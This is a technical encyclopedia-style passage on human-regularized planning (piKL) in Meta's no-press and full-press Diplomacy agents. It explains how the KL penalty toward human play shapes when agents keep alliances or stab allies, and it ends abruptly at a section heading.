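# Human-regularized planning in Diplomacy agents and its effect on alliance and betrayal

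## Diplomacy, alliances and the basic ideas of planning

Human-regularized planning is a way for a computer program to choose moves in a game by searching for ones that score well, with a penalty for departing from what people usually play. Researchers at Meta AI and their collaborators developed it between 2021 and 2022 for Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players make and break alliances. They used it in two agents, Diplodocus, which plays without talking, and Cicero, which negotiates in English. A chess program can ignore human habits because it only has to beat an opponent, but a Diplomacy player needs help from the other players and sometimes gains by attacking the ones who gave it. The agents' choices of whom to help and when to turn on a partner depended in part on the size of the penalty and on their planning afresh every turn.

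### The game

Allan B. Calhamer completed the design of Diplomacy in 1954. The players play Austria, England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia and Turkey on a map of Europe before the First World War. Of the map's 75 provinces, 34 contain a supply centre, and each centre supports one army or fleet. A player who controls 18 centres, a bare majority, wins outright. Each power begins with three centres and three units, except Russia, which has four of each, and the other 12 centres start unoccupied. Calhamer (1975) points out in *Introduction to Diplomacy* that once the players have occupied those 12, a power holds about five centres on average and can expand only at another power's expense.

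The official rulebook, Renegade Game Studios' *The Rules of Diplomacy* (2023), allows only one element of chance, the draw that decides who plays which country. Each game year has a spring turn and a fall turn. Players first negotiate, usually in private pairs. Then everyone secretly writes one order for each unit, and everyone reveals them at once. A unit can hold its province, move to a neighbouring one or support another unit; a fleet at sea can also convoy an army across the water. After the fall turn, players count their supply centres and add or remove units to match.

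All units are equally strong and a province has room for only one, so a lone attacker cannot push out a lone defender. Support can break the tie. Suppose a French army in Marseilles moves to Burgundy, where a German army stands, and a second French army in Gascony gives up its own move to support the attack. France now has a strength of two against one, and the German army has to retreat. If another German army in Munich supports the defence, the strengths are equal and nobody moves. A third power can also cancel the French support by attacking Gascony from any province other than Burgundy, even if that attack fails.

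Neighbours of similar size can usually match each other's supports, so neither can advance. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues explain in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022), the paper that introduced Cicero, that this is why players mostly cannot make progress alone. One army from a third country is often enough to break the stalemate, and the rules let a unit support another player's unit, with or without that player's consent. This support is the main visible form of cooperation in the game.

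A unit that supports another cannot move that turn. A support order must also name the exact move it supports, so an army in Bohemia that supports Munich's move to Silesia achieves nothing if the army in Munich goes to Tyrolia. Even players on good terms benefit from support only if their orders match, whether by agreement or by a correct guess.

### Agreements and stabs

Players may say anything during negotiations, and nothing they say or sign binds them. Calhamer writes in *The Invention of Diplomacy* (1974) that permission to lie came up "almost incidentally". He explains that it was realistic, and that the alternative was to write contract law into the rules of a parlour game.

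Players form alliances anyway. Calhamer argues that some alliances will probably be kept, and that a player without any makes the others suspicious and invites a pre-emptive attack. Some agreements are also self-enforcing. For example, Germany and Russia might both promise to stay out of Silesia, Prussia, Livonia and the Baltic Sea. None of these has a supply centre, so a treacherous first move into one of them captures nothing and gives the victim a turn to respond.

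Players call an attack on a partner a stab, though they disagree about which attacks count. In *Stabbing Made Easy*, Beyerlein counts only an attack so overwhelming that it wins the game or finishes the victim as a serious opponent. A broader definition works better for studying agents, in which a stab is any attack on a player who had reason, from words or earlier moves, to expect cooperation. This definition includes small and clumsy betrayals and applies to games where players cannot talk, but it excludes attacks on open enemies.

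Calhamer advises players never to stab an ally for a single unit, and to stab only when the attack prevents retaliation. A success can quickly change the balance. If a player leads an opponent by five units to four and takes one of the opponent's centres, the lead becomes six to three.

Strong players pass up stabs that look excellent on the board. In *Stabbing*, Andrew Goff, who was also one of Cicero's Diplomacy experts, describes a position in which England can take three centres from its French ally with hardly any risk. England has the best position on the board, and the attack would probably bring it to between 13 and 16 centres. Goff still would not attack, because the centres England needs to reach the winning total of 18 lie behind a defensive line in the east and south, which will break only if France keeps pressing on it. By stabbing France, England would gain territory but give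 up the win. This case is awkward for anyone building a planning program, because the gain appears within a turn or two and the damage appears years later in the game.

### Cooperation without talk

In full-press Diplomacy, players negotiate freely before each set of moves. In no-press Diplomacy, also called gunboat, they exchange no messages but still communicate through their orders, which everyone sees after each turn. *No Press Diplomacy* (Paquette, Lu et al., 2019) lists some of the conventions: massing units on a border declares war, a support order proposes an alliance, and an order to convoy someone's unit to Switzerland, which no unit can enter, proposes a draw. Where the game accepts impossible orders, players use those too. For example, a Russian army in St Petersburg can "support" an attack from Paris on London, which it cannot reach, to hint that France should turn on England.

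Players can also signal friendly intentions simply by not attacking, as the playing site vDiplomacy tells newcomers. This signal is ambiguous, though, because a neighbour who leaves a border alone may only be busy elsewhere. A support order is clearer because the supporting unit gives up its own move. Players still have to choose whom to support. In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022), one of the experts who reviewed games remarked that offering friendship to every power amounts to offering it to none.

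Researchers therefore tend to measure cooperation by counting cross-player supports, but their methods differ. Paquette and colleagues calculated these supports as a share of all support orders and checked whether the support affected the outcome. Anthony, Eccles and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration*, calculated them as a share of all actions and used a different test of success, so percentages from the two papers are not comparable. Neither method detects an alliance in which two players simply leave each other alone.

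### The score

Most games end without a player reaching 18 centres. About 60% of the human games that Paquette and colleagues collected were draws. To grade such games the Meta researchers used sum-of-squares scoring, in which player $i$, holding $C_i$ centres at the end, receives

$$\frac{C_i^2}{\sum_j C_j^2}.$$

An outright winner scores 100% and everyone else scores zero. The seven players' scores always add up to 100%, so the average is 1/7, or about 14.3%. An agent that scores 14% over many games is doing about as well as the average player, and one that scores 28% is getting about twice the average score.

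Squaring centre counts favours larger powers. In the invented position below, A and B are allies. The middle column shows each of them taking one centre from C, and the last column shows A taking two centres from B instead.

| Player | Now | A and B attack C | A stabs B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 centres, 42.0% | 11 centres, 47.3% | 12 centres, 56.7% |
| B | 8 centres, 26.9% | 9 centres, 31.6% | 6 centres, 14.2% |
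| C | 6 centres, 15.1% | 4 centres, 6.3% | 6 centres, 14.2% |
| D | 5 centres, 10.5% | 5 centres, 9.8% | 5 centres, 9.8% |
| E | 3 centres, 3.8% | 3 centres, 3.5% | 3 centres, 3.5% |
| F | 2 centres, 1.7% | 2 centres, 1.6% | 2 centres, 1.6% |
| G | 0 centres, 0% | 0 centres, 0% | 0 centres, 0% |

If the game stopped there, the stab would be worth about nine points more to A than loyalty. But if it goes on, A has an angry neighbour with six units, which the table does not account for. The middle column also shows that two players can gain at once, which is impossible in chess, although one player's gain is always a loss to the rest taken together.

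### How a program plans

An action in Diplomacy is a complete set of orders, one for each of a player's units. A unit has about 26 valid orders on average, so three units have about 17,000 possible combinations and ten units have more than a hundred trillion, which is too many for any program to try.

A policy assigns a probability to each action a player could take in a given position. Players need to vary their actions because opponents can exploit predictable play. In Calhamer's example, an Italian fleet must guard both Naples and Tunis against one Turkish fleet. The fleets block each other if they head for the same centre; otherwise Turkey takes one. If Italy always covers Naples, it will lose Tunis. When the two centres are worth the same, each side does best to choose between them at random with even odds. These policies form an equilibrium, which means that neither side can improve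 its chances by changing only its own policy.

An imitation policy is a neural network trained on recorded games to predict which orders a human gave in each position, a procedure also known as behavioural cloning. It is trained to match human play rather than to win, so it reproduces what people tend to do, including their blunders. If people often stab an ally in some kind of position, the policy often does too.

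A value function is a trained network that estimates each player's expected final score from a given position, which lets a program stop searching early. The planners in this research consider possible orders for the current turn only and rely on the value function to account for everything after that. In Goff's example, that one estimate would have to reflect all the long-run disadvantages of betraying France.

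In self-play training, an agent improves by playing against copies of itself. In two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, suitable self-play methods approach an equilibrium. If the game is balanced, an equilibrium policy does not lose on average against any opponent. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues stress that this guarantee no longer holds when cooperation matters, because there may be many ways to cooperate and humans use only a few of them.

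A support order can fail when two allies expect different equilibria. Suppose an Austrian army in Budapest could attack either Galicia or Rumania, both in enemy hands, and a Russian army in Ukraine could support either attack. Both choosing Galicia is an equilibrium, and so is both choosing Rumania. Copies of one agent will settle on one equilibrium and do well together. A human partner who expects the other one gets a useless support order and may take it for a refusal to help.

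### Measuring distance from human play

To penalize a program for departing from human play, its designers need a measure of how far one policy lies from another. The usual choice is the KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler). For a program's policy $\pi$ and a human imitation policy $\tau$ it is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \parallel \tau) = \sum_a \pi(a)\,\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\tau(a)},$$

where the sum runs over all actions $a$. Take a position with just two actions, "keep the alliance" and "stab". Humans keep the alliance 90% of the time and stab 10% of the time, and the program is considering even odds. The divergence is

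$$0.5\,\ln\frac{0.5}{0.9} + 0.5\,\ln\frac{0.5}{0.1} \approx -0.294 + 0.805 = 0.511.$$

A program that matched the human probabilities exactly would score 0. One that never stabbed would score 0.105, and one that always stabbed would score 2.303. The score is high when the program often takes actions that humans seldom take, and infinite if it gives any probability to an action that the human policy gives none. Swapping the two policies also changes the score. If the program plays 90/10 and the humans 50/50, it is 0.368.

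The methods piKL and DiL-piKL subtract a multiple of this number from the expected score. The formula does not favour loyalty as such, so the penalty protects an ally only to the extent that the people in the data tended to stay loyal. Where humans stab half the time, always stabbing and always staying loyal are equally far from the human policy (0.693 each), and the penalty discourages both equally.

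### Cooperating, keeping one's word and meaning it

People who argue about whether these agents were trustworthy often fail to distinguish whether an agent cooperates, whether it does what it said it would do, and whether it meant what it said at the time. Almost any combination of the three is possible.

In Diplomacy, being honest, keeping one's word and cooperating are different things. Suppose England tells France, "I will support you into Belgium." If England means it but then gets a better offer from Germany and attacks France, it has broken its word without having lied. If England is lying but later finds that supporting France suits it, it keeps its word even though the message was dishonest when sent. If England announces an attack on France and carries it out, it has been honest but has not cooperated. In a no-press game, where nobody makes promises in words, an agent can still cooperate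 or refuse to, but the question of honesty does not arise in the same way.

When Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues prepared Cicero's training data, they wanted to label each human message with the moves it was about. They could not simply use the moves that followed, because some senders had been lying and others had changed their plans after later messages. These two cases look identical in the game record, and each needed a separate remedy.

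Judging cooperation, promise-keeping and sincerity requires different evidence. The orders on the board are enough to show whether an agent cooperates. Judging whether it keeps its word also requires its messages and a rule for what counts as a promise. Sincerity depends on what the agent planned to do when it sent the message. Human players keep that plan in their heads, but a program such as Cicero computes it explicitly, so its developers can save it and compare it with the program's later orders.

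## 2019 to 2021: Planners without a human anchor and the loss of cooperation

The first neural Diplomacy agents learned to imitate people, then improved through further training or search. Nothing in this second stage required them to keep playing like people, and some became very strong in games with copies of themselves but did poorly with other players.

### Imitation, then self-play

Earlier Diplomacy programs mostly followed handwritten rules. Paquette and colleagues replaced the rules with DipNet, a neural network trained on a dataset of more than 150,000 human games. It correctly predicted about 61% of the orders people gave individual units and 23.5% of their complete sets of orders.

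They then trained the network with about a million steps of reinforcement learning, which makes actions more likely when they lead to reward. One network played all seven powers. Its reward was the average of two scores. The first was a point for each supply centre gained, minus a point for each one lost. The second was a final prize of 34 points, which went to an outright winner or, in a draw, was shared among the players in proportion to their centres.

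The extra training made no significant difference to DipNet's rating, but it changed how the agent cooperated. Paquette and colleagues ran 1,000 games for each version, with copies of that version in all seven seats, and counted a cross-player support as effective if the attack or defence would have failed without it. The last column below is the product of the other two.

| Players | Cross-player share of all supports | Effective share of those | Effective cross-player supports per 1,000 supports |
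|---|---|---|---|
| Humans, full-press | 14.4% | 23.6% | 34 |
| Humans, no-press | 14.7% | 7.7% | 11 |
| DipNet, imitation only | 7.4% | 10.2% | 8 |
| DipNet after reinforcement learning | 9.1% | 5.3% | 5 |

After reinforcement learning, the agent supported other players more often, but its help mattered about a third less often. It was playing with copies of itself, so unfamiliar partners cannot explain the drop. The reward may be partly responsible, since a support that wins a centre for another player brings the supporter no immediate reward. Paquette and colleagues note that simple reinforcement learning also tends to miss the cooperative solution in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players do well by cooperating but each gains in the short run by refusing.

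These counts should be read with caution because a support that doesn't affect the outcome on the board may still be a signal. This is probably why humans in no-press games have a lower share of effective supports than the imitation agent. *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* also reports a different pattern for an agent trained with the same reinforcement-learning method. That agent supported others less often, but more of its supports matched what the other player did. Self-play clearly changed cooperation, but whether it made cooperation worse depends partly on the measure.

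### One-turn lookahead

Gray, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search*, kept the imitation policy as it was and added search during the game. They trained the policy on 46,148 games from the site webDiplomacy, copying only players with above-average ratings, and trained a value function to predict the final sum-of-squares scores. On every turn their agent, SearchBot, goes through four steps:

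1. For each of the seven players, it lists the most probable actions under the imitation policy, usually five for every unit the player has. A player with four units gets 20 candidates.
2. To score a combination of seven actions, it carries them out on a simulated board, lets the imitation policy play everyone's next two or three movement turns, and takes the value function's estimate of the resulting position.
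3. It runs a procedure called regret matching, which adjusts all seven players' probabilities over their candidates until they are close to an equilibrium for this turn.
4. It draws an action from its own final probabilities and submits it.

This is one-turn lookahead, because the search chooses orders only for the current turn.

Regret matching starts with equal probabilities. In each round it draws one action for every player and works out how much better or worse each of player $i$'s candidates would have done, against the others' drawn actions, than the player's current mixture. It adds the difference to a running total, the regret of that candidate:

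$$R_i(a) \leftarrow R_i(a) + v_i(a, a_{-i}) - \sum_{a'} \pi_i(a')\,v_i(a', a_{-i}).$$

Here $v_i$ is player $i$'s estimated score and $a_{-i}$ are the other players' sampled actions. In the next round, each player chooses each candidate action that has positive regret with probability proportional to that regret, and candidates with negative regret get zero probability.

For example, an Austrian army can attack Galicia or Rumania, and a Russian army can support either attack. If each player scores 20% when the orders match and 14% when they do not, each expects 17% at even odds, whatever the other chooses. If both first draw Galicia, Galicia's regret becomes +3 and Rumania's −3, and both players choose Galicia from then on. If both first draw Rumania, they settle on Rumania. After a mismatch, the procedure returns to even odds two rounds later and draws again. Chance therefore decides which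 equilibrium they reach, and the formula does not favour the one that people would expect.

Human data limited this problem in SearchBot because it supplied the candidates and the simulated later turns. Gray and colleagues checked whether separate runs of the search reached incompatible equilibria, and found that the average of two runs' policies was about as close to equilibrium as a single run's policy.

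Among the candidates, however, the search could depart from human habits for small gains. In one run for the opening turn, published by Gray and colleagues, the imitation policy gave a probability of 62% to a Turkish opening that moves the army in Smyrna to Constantinople, and 25% to one that moves it to Armenia, next to the Russian centre of Sevastopol. After the search, the quiet opening had a probability of 3% and the threatening one 83%. This change was based on estimated scores of 12.8% for the quiet opening and 13.8% for the threatening one.

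SearchBot still did well against people. It played 116 anonymous games on webDiplomacy with an average score of 26.6% and a standard error of 3.2 points, and the site's rating system ranked it 17th among 901 no-press players. The researchers kept fixing and updating it during the three months of play, so the score covers more than one version. Two leading human players, Doug Moore and Marvin Fried, also played 35 games against six copies of each of three agents. They averaged 39.1% against DipNet, 22.5% against the new imitation policy alone and 5.7% against SearchBot.

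Gray and colleagues also tested a simpler planner, which assumed that the other six players would follow the imitation policy, a model of human play, and chose the best reply to it. Against six copies of that policy, it scored 69.3%, well above SearchBot's 52.7%. Against six SearchBots it scored only 11.1%, because its assumption about the other players no longer held.

SearchBot's weaknesses showed most in how it treated allies. When one power was about to win and the rest needed to unite, it sometimes kept attacking the players it should have been helping. Gray and colleagues confirmed that this happened in some positions because none of the candidate actions could prevent the loss. Another possible cause is that the network received only the board and the most recent orders, so it could not properly predict how people would behave after an attack. SearchBot also began a new search every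 turn, with only the board and those recent orders to carry an alliance forward.

Goff reviewed seven of SearchBot's games for Gray and colleagues. In one, SearchBot played Italy and attacked Austria in 1902, had stopped by 1905, and then attacked again. Goff complained of "another flip/flop" and gave it three out of ten. In another, it played France and kept fighting Germany when it needed to help Italy stop another power from winning, and Goff held it partly responsible for the defeat. But he gave ten out of ten to a game it played as England, and praised it for passing up several chances to attack Russia. These games were selected, so they illustrate the kinds of mistake SearchBot made but don't show how common those mistakes were.

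### Human moves as candidates

*Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* describes a DeepMind agent that uses search in training as well as in play. The agent chooses its actions by sampled best response: it draws a set of candidate actions and several samples of what the other six players might do, then picks the candidate with the highest average value across those samples. Starting from an imitation policy, the researchers have agents play whole games this way, train a new policy and value function on the results, and repeat.

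If each new version only learns to beat the last one, the versions can cycle, as in rock, paper, scissors. Two of the three main variants therefore approximate fictitious play, in which players respond to the whole history of earlier policies. Bakhtin and colleagues wrote in 2022 that this was meant to reduce drift from human conventions, though the 2020 paper justifies it by convergence.

The choice of candidates had a more direct effect on drift. The DeepMind researchers tried drawing them from the original imitation policy, from the latest trained policy, or equally from both. The scores below are averages over versions of the method. In this paper, a winner scored 100% and the survivors split a draw equally, so an even result is again 14.3%.

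| Source of candidates in training | One agent among six DipNets | One agent among six trained agents |
|---|---|---|
| Human imitation policy | 25.5% | 9.3% |
| Half human, half latest policy | 21.4% | 15.5% |
| Latest policy | 13.7% | 14.4% |

Agents that took candidate moves only from their own latest policy did no better among DipNets than another DipNet would have, but a single DipNet among six of these agents scored just 1.6%. They had become much stronger in games among themselves but no stronger among human-like players. Keeping human candidate moves prevented this, although agents with only human candidates did somewhat worse against trained opponents. The method is crude because it determines which moves the search considers but does not discourage the search from choosing the least human of them.

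The same researchers measured how often two powers within reach of each other both refrained from intruding on the other. This happened less often after training, so there was more fighting. Conflict on one turn predicted conflict on the next about as well as before training, which suggests that the agents did not change enemies more often. The agents also supported other players' defences less and their attacks more.

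### Training without human games

*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) introduced DORA (Double Oracle Reinforcement learning for Action exploration), an agent trained without any human games. One network proposes actions and another estimates values, and both start with random weights.

DORA learns by playing all the powers itself. On each turn, the proposal network draws 250 actions per player, and the program keeps up to 50 of the most probable. A method called double oracle then searches for good actions that the network missed. It changes the orders of a few neighbouring units in promising actions and adds a new version if it does clearly better against the current equilibrium. Without this step, a strong action to which the network gave a low probability might never become a candidate. Regret matching computes an approximate equilibrium $\sigma$ over the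 candidates, and the players mostly follow it but occasionally choose at random to explore.

Each turn also supplies training data. The proposal network learns to predict $\sigma$, and the value function moves towards the score that $\sigma$ leads one to expect a turn later:

$$V(s) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,V(s) + \alpha\Big(r(s) + \gamma \sum_{a} \sigma(a)\,V(f(s,a))\Big).$$

In this formula, $s$ is the position, $a$ is a combination of all players' actions, $f(s,a)$ is the position that follows, and $r(s)$ is any reward received. The learning rate $\alpha$ sets the size of each update, and $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. Better values lead to better equilibria, which serve as better training targets.

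SearchBot's value function estimates how a position will turn out if people play on from it. Because of the loop, DORA's estimates how it will turn out if DORA plays every power. Its estimates of how much an alliance will help a player, or how much a stab will hurt the player who makes it, therefore depend on how copies of DORA would respond.

DORA did extremely well in a two-player version of the game, France against Austria. It played 26 games against five top players of that version, including the one ranked first on webDiplomacy, and scored 87%, or 78% after a correction for luck. It won all 13 of its games as Austria. This version has no allies, and whatever one side gains the other loses.

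For the seven-player game, Bakhtin and colleagues again trained DORA from scratch. They also trained a human-initialized agent, which started from networks trained on human games and kept using the original human policy to propose actions during self-play. They then ran games with one copy of one agent and six copies of another.

| Single agent | Among six SearchBots | Among six DORAs | Among six human-initialized agents |
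|---|---|---|---|
| SearchBot | – | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| DORA | 11.0% | – | 2.2% |
| Human-initialized agent | 36.3% | 3.2% | – |

DORA scored below the even result of 14.3% among SearchBots, and SearchBot did far worse among DORAs. The second result could simply mean that six strong players beat a weak one. Two DORAs that differed only in the random seed of their training provide a better test. They should have been about equally strong, yet one scored 7.5% among six copies of the other, and the other scored 3.2% in the reverse arrangement. This is a single pair of runs, but differences in skill do not explain both low scores well.

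DORA did not do well with real people either. It averaged 13% in a 2022 tournament, and experts who reviewed its games mostly found it bad at working with others.

### Why more computing power does not help

Bakhtin and colleagues explain the results by incompatible equilibria: separate training runs may settle on different ways to cooperate.

Two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss do not have this problem because, as *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* points out, their equilibria are interchangeable. If Italy and Turkey compute different equilibria for the contest over Naples and Tunis, Italy's half of one and Turkey's half of the other still form an equilibrium, so neither side needs to know which one the other found. In the Galicia and Rumania example, by contrast, combining half of one equilibrium with half of the other wastes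 a support order.

Suppose cooperation in a whole game depended on ten such choices, each with two equally good answers. Two agents trained separately would agree on all ten with probability $1/2^{10}$, or about one in a thousand. Real conventions are neither independent nor equally likely, so the exact number means little, but the example shows how quickly the chance of a match can fall as choices are added.

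An agent cannot learn which conventions people have chosen from more self-play, because the rules of the game do not contain that information and copies of the agent all share the same habits. Its training score can therefore keep rising while it remains a poor partner for humans. Bakhtin and colleagues wrote in 2022 that even infinite computing power and memory would not remove this risk. They gave the example of agents that learn to talk only among themselves, which would almost certainly not end up speaking English, however long they trained.

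Self-play had already produced an agent that beat experts at six-player poker, so the number of players is not the main difficulty. Alliances matter much less in poker than in Diplomacy, because poker players often fold until only two are left and the rules forbid collusion.

Other researchers have tried to train agents without any human data and still have them work well with humans. Bakhtin and colleagues wrote that, by 2022, these methods had some success in simplified settings but had not matched people in large cooperative games.

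### Why a human starting point is not enough

Against six SearchBots, the human-initialized agent scored 36.3% and DORA scored 11.0%, which shows how much the starting point matters. But the same set of experiments showed that the benefit of starting from human data faded as self-play continued. Bakhtin and colleagues tested the agent at several stages of its training, together with a variant that also updated the proposals used in its self-play games.

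| Training updates | Human proposals kept, among six SearchBots | Proposals updated, among six SearchBots |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 36.3% | – |
| 100,000 | 34.3% | 20.5% |
| 300,000 | 28.4% | 18.6% |

Both agents did worse against human-like opponents as they trained longer, and the one that updated its proposals did much worse at each stage where both were tested. Their scores against six DipNets fell in the same way.

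The training loop explains this. Human data sets the networks' initial values, but every later update comes from an equilibrium based only on score. If that equilibrium is slightly less human-like than the last one, an agent that updates its proposals will suggest slightly less human-like actions in the next games. The value function then learns what positions are worth under that play, and the next equilibrium can move further from human behavior. Fixed human proposals slow this process, but the value function and the choice among the proposed actions can still drift.

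In 2022, Bakhtin and colleagues measured how often an agent's most probable action matched the human's choice in about 630 held-out human games. The comparison confirmed that DORA and the human-initialized variant with updated proposals both drifted away from human play as training went on. By the end, both predicted human moves far less accurately than an agent trained with a penalty for departing from human play, and they scored far lower against human-like opponents.

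Stopping training early keeps more of the human conventions and gave the best result in the 2021 experiments. But the designers have to find the right moment to stop, and they give up whatever the agent could still have learned about tactics.

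## 2021 and 2022: piKL and the penalty for departing from human play

The 2021 agents drifted away from human play because nothing in their later training kept them close to it. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) introduced piKL, a search method that keeps a planner close to human play by subtracting a penalty from its expected score when its policy departs from an imitation policy. The planner applies the penalty on every turn, so the effect doesn't fade over time.

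Jacob and colleagues wanted agents that were both strong and human-like, which neither imitation nor search provided. Imitation policies tend to be weaker than the people they imitate. One of the Maia chess models, for example, learned from players rated 1900 to 1999 on the site Lichess, but it plays clearly below their level except in the fastest games. Go networks trained on the games of top players have not risen above the middle ranks of experts. Search adds the planning that these networks lack, but a planner will depart from human habits for a small estimated gain, as SearchBot did with its one-turn lookahead.

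### Score minus a penalty

In piKL, each player $i$ tries to maximize

$$\mathcal{U}_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) = u_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) - \lambda_i\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_i \parallel \tau_i).$$

Here $u_i$ is the player's expected score, $\pi_i$ is its policy, and $\pi_{-i}$ stands for the other players' policies. The anchor policy $\tau_i$ is an imitation policy, and the anchor strength $\lambda_i$ sets the size of the penalty. At $\lambda_i = 0$, the player maximizes only its expected score. As $\lambda_i$ grows, its best policy gets closer to the anchor.

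The anchor strength $\lambda$ sets how heavily the agent weighs human-likeness against score. Diplomacy scores run from 0 to 1, so at $\lambda = 0.1$ each unit of divergence carries a penalty equal to ten percentage points of score. An agent that stabs half the time where people stab 10% of the time has a divergence of 0.511. Its penalty is about 5 points at $\lambda = 0.1$, but only 0.05 points at $\lambda = 0.001$. The effect of a given $\lambda$ depends on the game's scoring range. In the cooperative card game Hanabi, where values run from −25 to 25, Jacob and colleagues used anchor strengths as high as 50.

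The search gives all seven players this objective, so it models opponents as looking for good moves while staying close to human play. SearchBot's search modeled the other players as seeking only score, at least among the candidate moves it considered. The simpler planner that chose the best reply to the imitation policy modeled them as never looking ahead. $\lambda$ determines where piKL falls between these two approaches.

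### From human probabilities to the agent's

Suppose that the other players' policies are fixed, so that each action $a$ has a known expected score $Q(a)$. The player then needs the probabilities that maximize

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,Q(a) - \lambda \sum_a \pi(a)\,\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\tau(a)}.$$

At the maximum, the player can't gain by shifting a little probability from one action to another. This means that $Q(a) - \lambda \ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\tau(a)}$ must have the same value for every action, which gives

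$$\pi(a) \propto \tau(a)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{Q(a)}{\lambda}\right).$$

The planner multiplies each action's human probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the action's expected score, then rescales the results to add up to 1, as the symbol $\propto$ indicates. If one action's expected score is higher than another's by $\lambda$, its odds against the other improve by a factor of $e$, or about 2.7. An action that people never take keeps its probability of zero, however high its expected score.

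In a real turn the others' policies aren't fixed, because each player's best policy depends on everyone else's. piKL works them all out together with a modified version of hedge, an older algorithm that, like regret matching, approaches an equilibrium through many rounds of simulated play. In Diplomacy the agent goes through these steps on every turn:

1. For each of the seven players, it draws up to 30 likely actions from the imitation policy.
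2. It computes a policy for every player over that player's candidates, using the formula below, and draws one action from each policy.
3. For each candidate, it works out the position that would follow if the other players took their drawn actions. A value function estimates the player's score from that position, and the agent updates the candidate's average.
4. It repeats the second and third steps until it has done 512 rounds.
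5. It averages each player's policies over all the rounds, and draws its own orders from its average policy.

In the notation that Bakhtin and colleagues adopted in 2022, the policy in round $t$ is

$$\pi_i^t(a) \propto \exp\!\left\{\frac{Q_i^{t-1}(a) + \lambda_i \ln \tau_i(a)}{\kappa_{t-1} + \lambda_i}\right\},$$

where $Q_i^{t-1}(a)$ is the average score of action $a$ over the earlier rounds. The number $\kappa$ shrinks towards zero, roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{t}$. While it is large, it flattens the differences between candidates, so the search tries most of them. As it vanishes, the formula turns into $\tau(a)\exp(Q(a)/\lambda)$. The average policy approaches the same form if the players' policies settle down.

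The planner uses the average because the policy can keep changing from round to round. In the contest over Naples and Tunis, for example, Italy may favour one centre, Turkey may respond, and Italy may then favour the other. The original guarantees for piKL apply to the average policy. Bakhtin and colleagues later proved that in two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, the policies of the last rounds also converge.

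Regret matching drops candidates with negative regret, but under piKL a slightly worse action remains likely if people often choose it.

### How much a stab has to gain

Take again the position in which people keep an alliance 90% of the time and stab 10% of the time. As an illustration, hold everyone else's play fixed, and suppose that keeping the alliance has an expected score of 0.30 and stabbing has one of 0.32. Dividing piKL's probability for one action by its probability for the other gives the odds of a stab:

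$$\frac{\pi(\text{stab})}{\pi(\text{keep})} = \frac{\tau(\text{stab})}{\tau(\text{keep})}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{Q(\text{stab}) - Q(\text{keep})}{\lambda}\right) = \frac{0.1}{0.9}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{0.02}{\lambda}\right).$$

The agent is as likely to stab as to keep the alliance when these odds equal 1. Solving for the difference in score gives the break-even gain:

$$Q(\text{stab}) - Q(\text{keep}) = \lambda \ln\frac{\tau(\text{keep})}{\tau(\text{stab})} = \lambda \ln 9 \approx 2.2\,\lambda.$$

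| Anchor strength λ | Factor by which the gain of 0.02 raises the odds | Chance of a stab | Break-even gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.22 | 12% | 0.22 |
| 0.01 | 7.39 | 45% | 0.022 |
| 0.001 | about 485 million | nearly 100% | 0.0022 |

At $\lambda = 0.1$ the agent behaves almost like the people in the data, and a stab would have to gain 22 points to become as likely as loyalty. At $\lambda = 0.001$ a gain of a fifth of a point is enough. Both agents have the same anchor and the same estimates, so readers can infer little about how a "human-regularized" agent treats its allies unless they also know $\lambda$.

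The break-even gain also depends on how often people stab in the position. The next table gives it in percentage points of score.

| How often people stab | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.01 | λ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 46 | 4.6 | 0.46 |
| 10% | 22 | 2.2 | 0.22 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 80% | −14 | −1.4 | −0.14 |

Where people stab half the time, the anchor favours neither option, and any expected gain from stabbing makes the agent more likely than not to stab. The anchor favours stabbing where people do it 80% of the time, so at $\lambda = 0.1$ the agent stabs more often than not even if it expects to lose up to 14 points by doing so.

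The anchor postpones a stab until the gain is large or people would also stab in that position. Early in an alliance, the gain is usually small and people seldom stab, so the anchor keeps the agent from stabbing. Later, the partner may move its units to a distant front and leave its centres open, which raises the gain. People may also stab more often then, which lowers the break-even point.

Some gains are large enough to overcome a weak anchor but not a strong one. In the invented position where a stab raised player A's score from 47.3% to 56.7%, if humans stabbed 10% of the time, the agent would have a 22% chance of stabbing at $\lambda = 0.1$ and would almost certainly stab at $\lambda = 0.01$.

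Because the agent draws its action at random, it can stab its ally even when the gain is below break-even. It also replans and draws again each turn. If the position in the example lasted for five turns, an agent at $\lambda = 0.1$ would have a 47% chance of stabbing at least once, and one at $\lambda = 0.01$ would have a 95% chance. Drawing directly from the human probabilities each turn would give a 41% chance.

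In one game as Turkey, SearchBot's imitation policy gave 62% to a quiet opening and 25% to one that threatened Russia, but its search switched to the threat for an estimated gain of one point. With the same estimates and everyone else's play held fixed, piKL at $\lambda = 0.1$ would make the threat less than half as likely as the quiet opening. At $\lambda = 0.01$ the two would be about equally likely, and at $\lambda = 0.001$ the agent would almost always choose the threat, as SearchBot did.

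The anchor can also make up for errors in the value function, which may miss the long-term harm that leads strong players to pass up some stabs. If the people in the data avoided a stab for this reason, the anchor gives that stab a low probability, even though the anchor contains no information about why they avoided it. At $\lambda = 0.001$, however, this protection amounts to only a fraction of a point, so a one-point error in the value function would outweigh it.

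### Choosing the human convention

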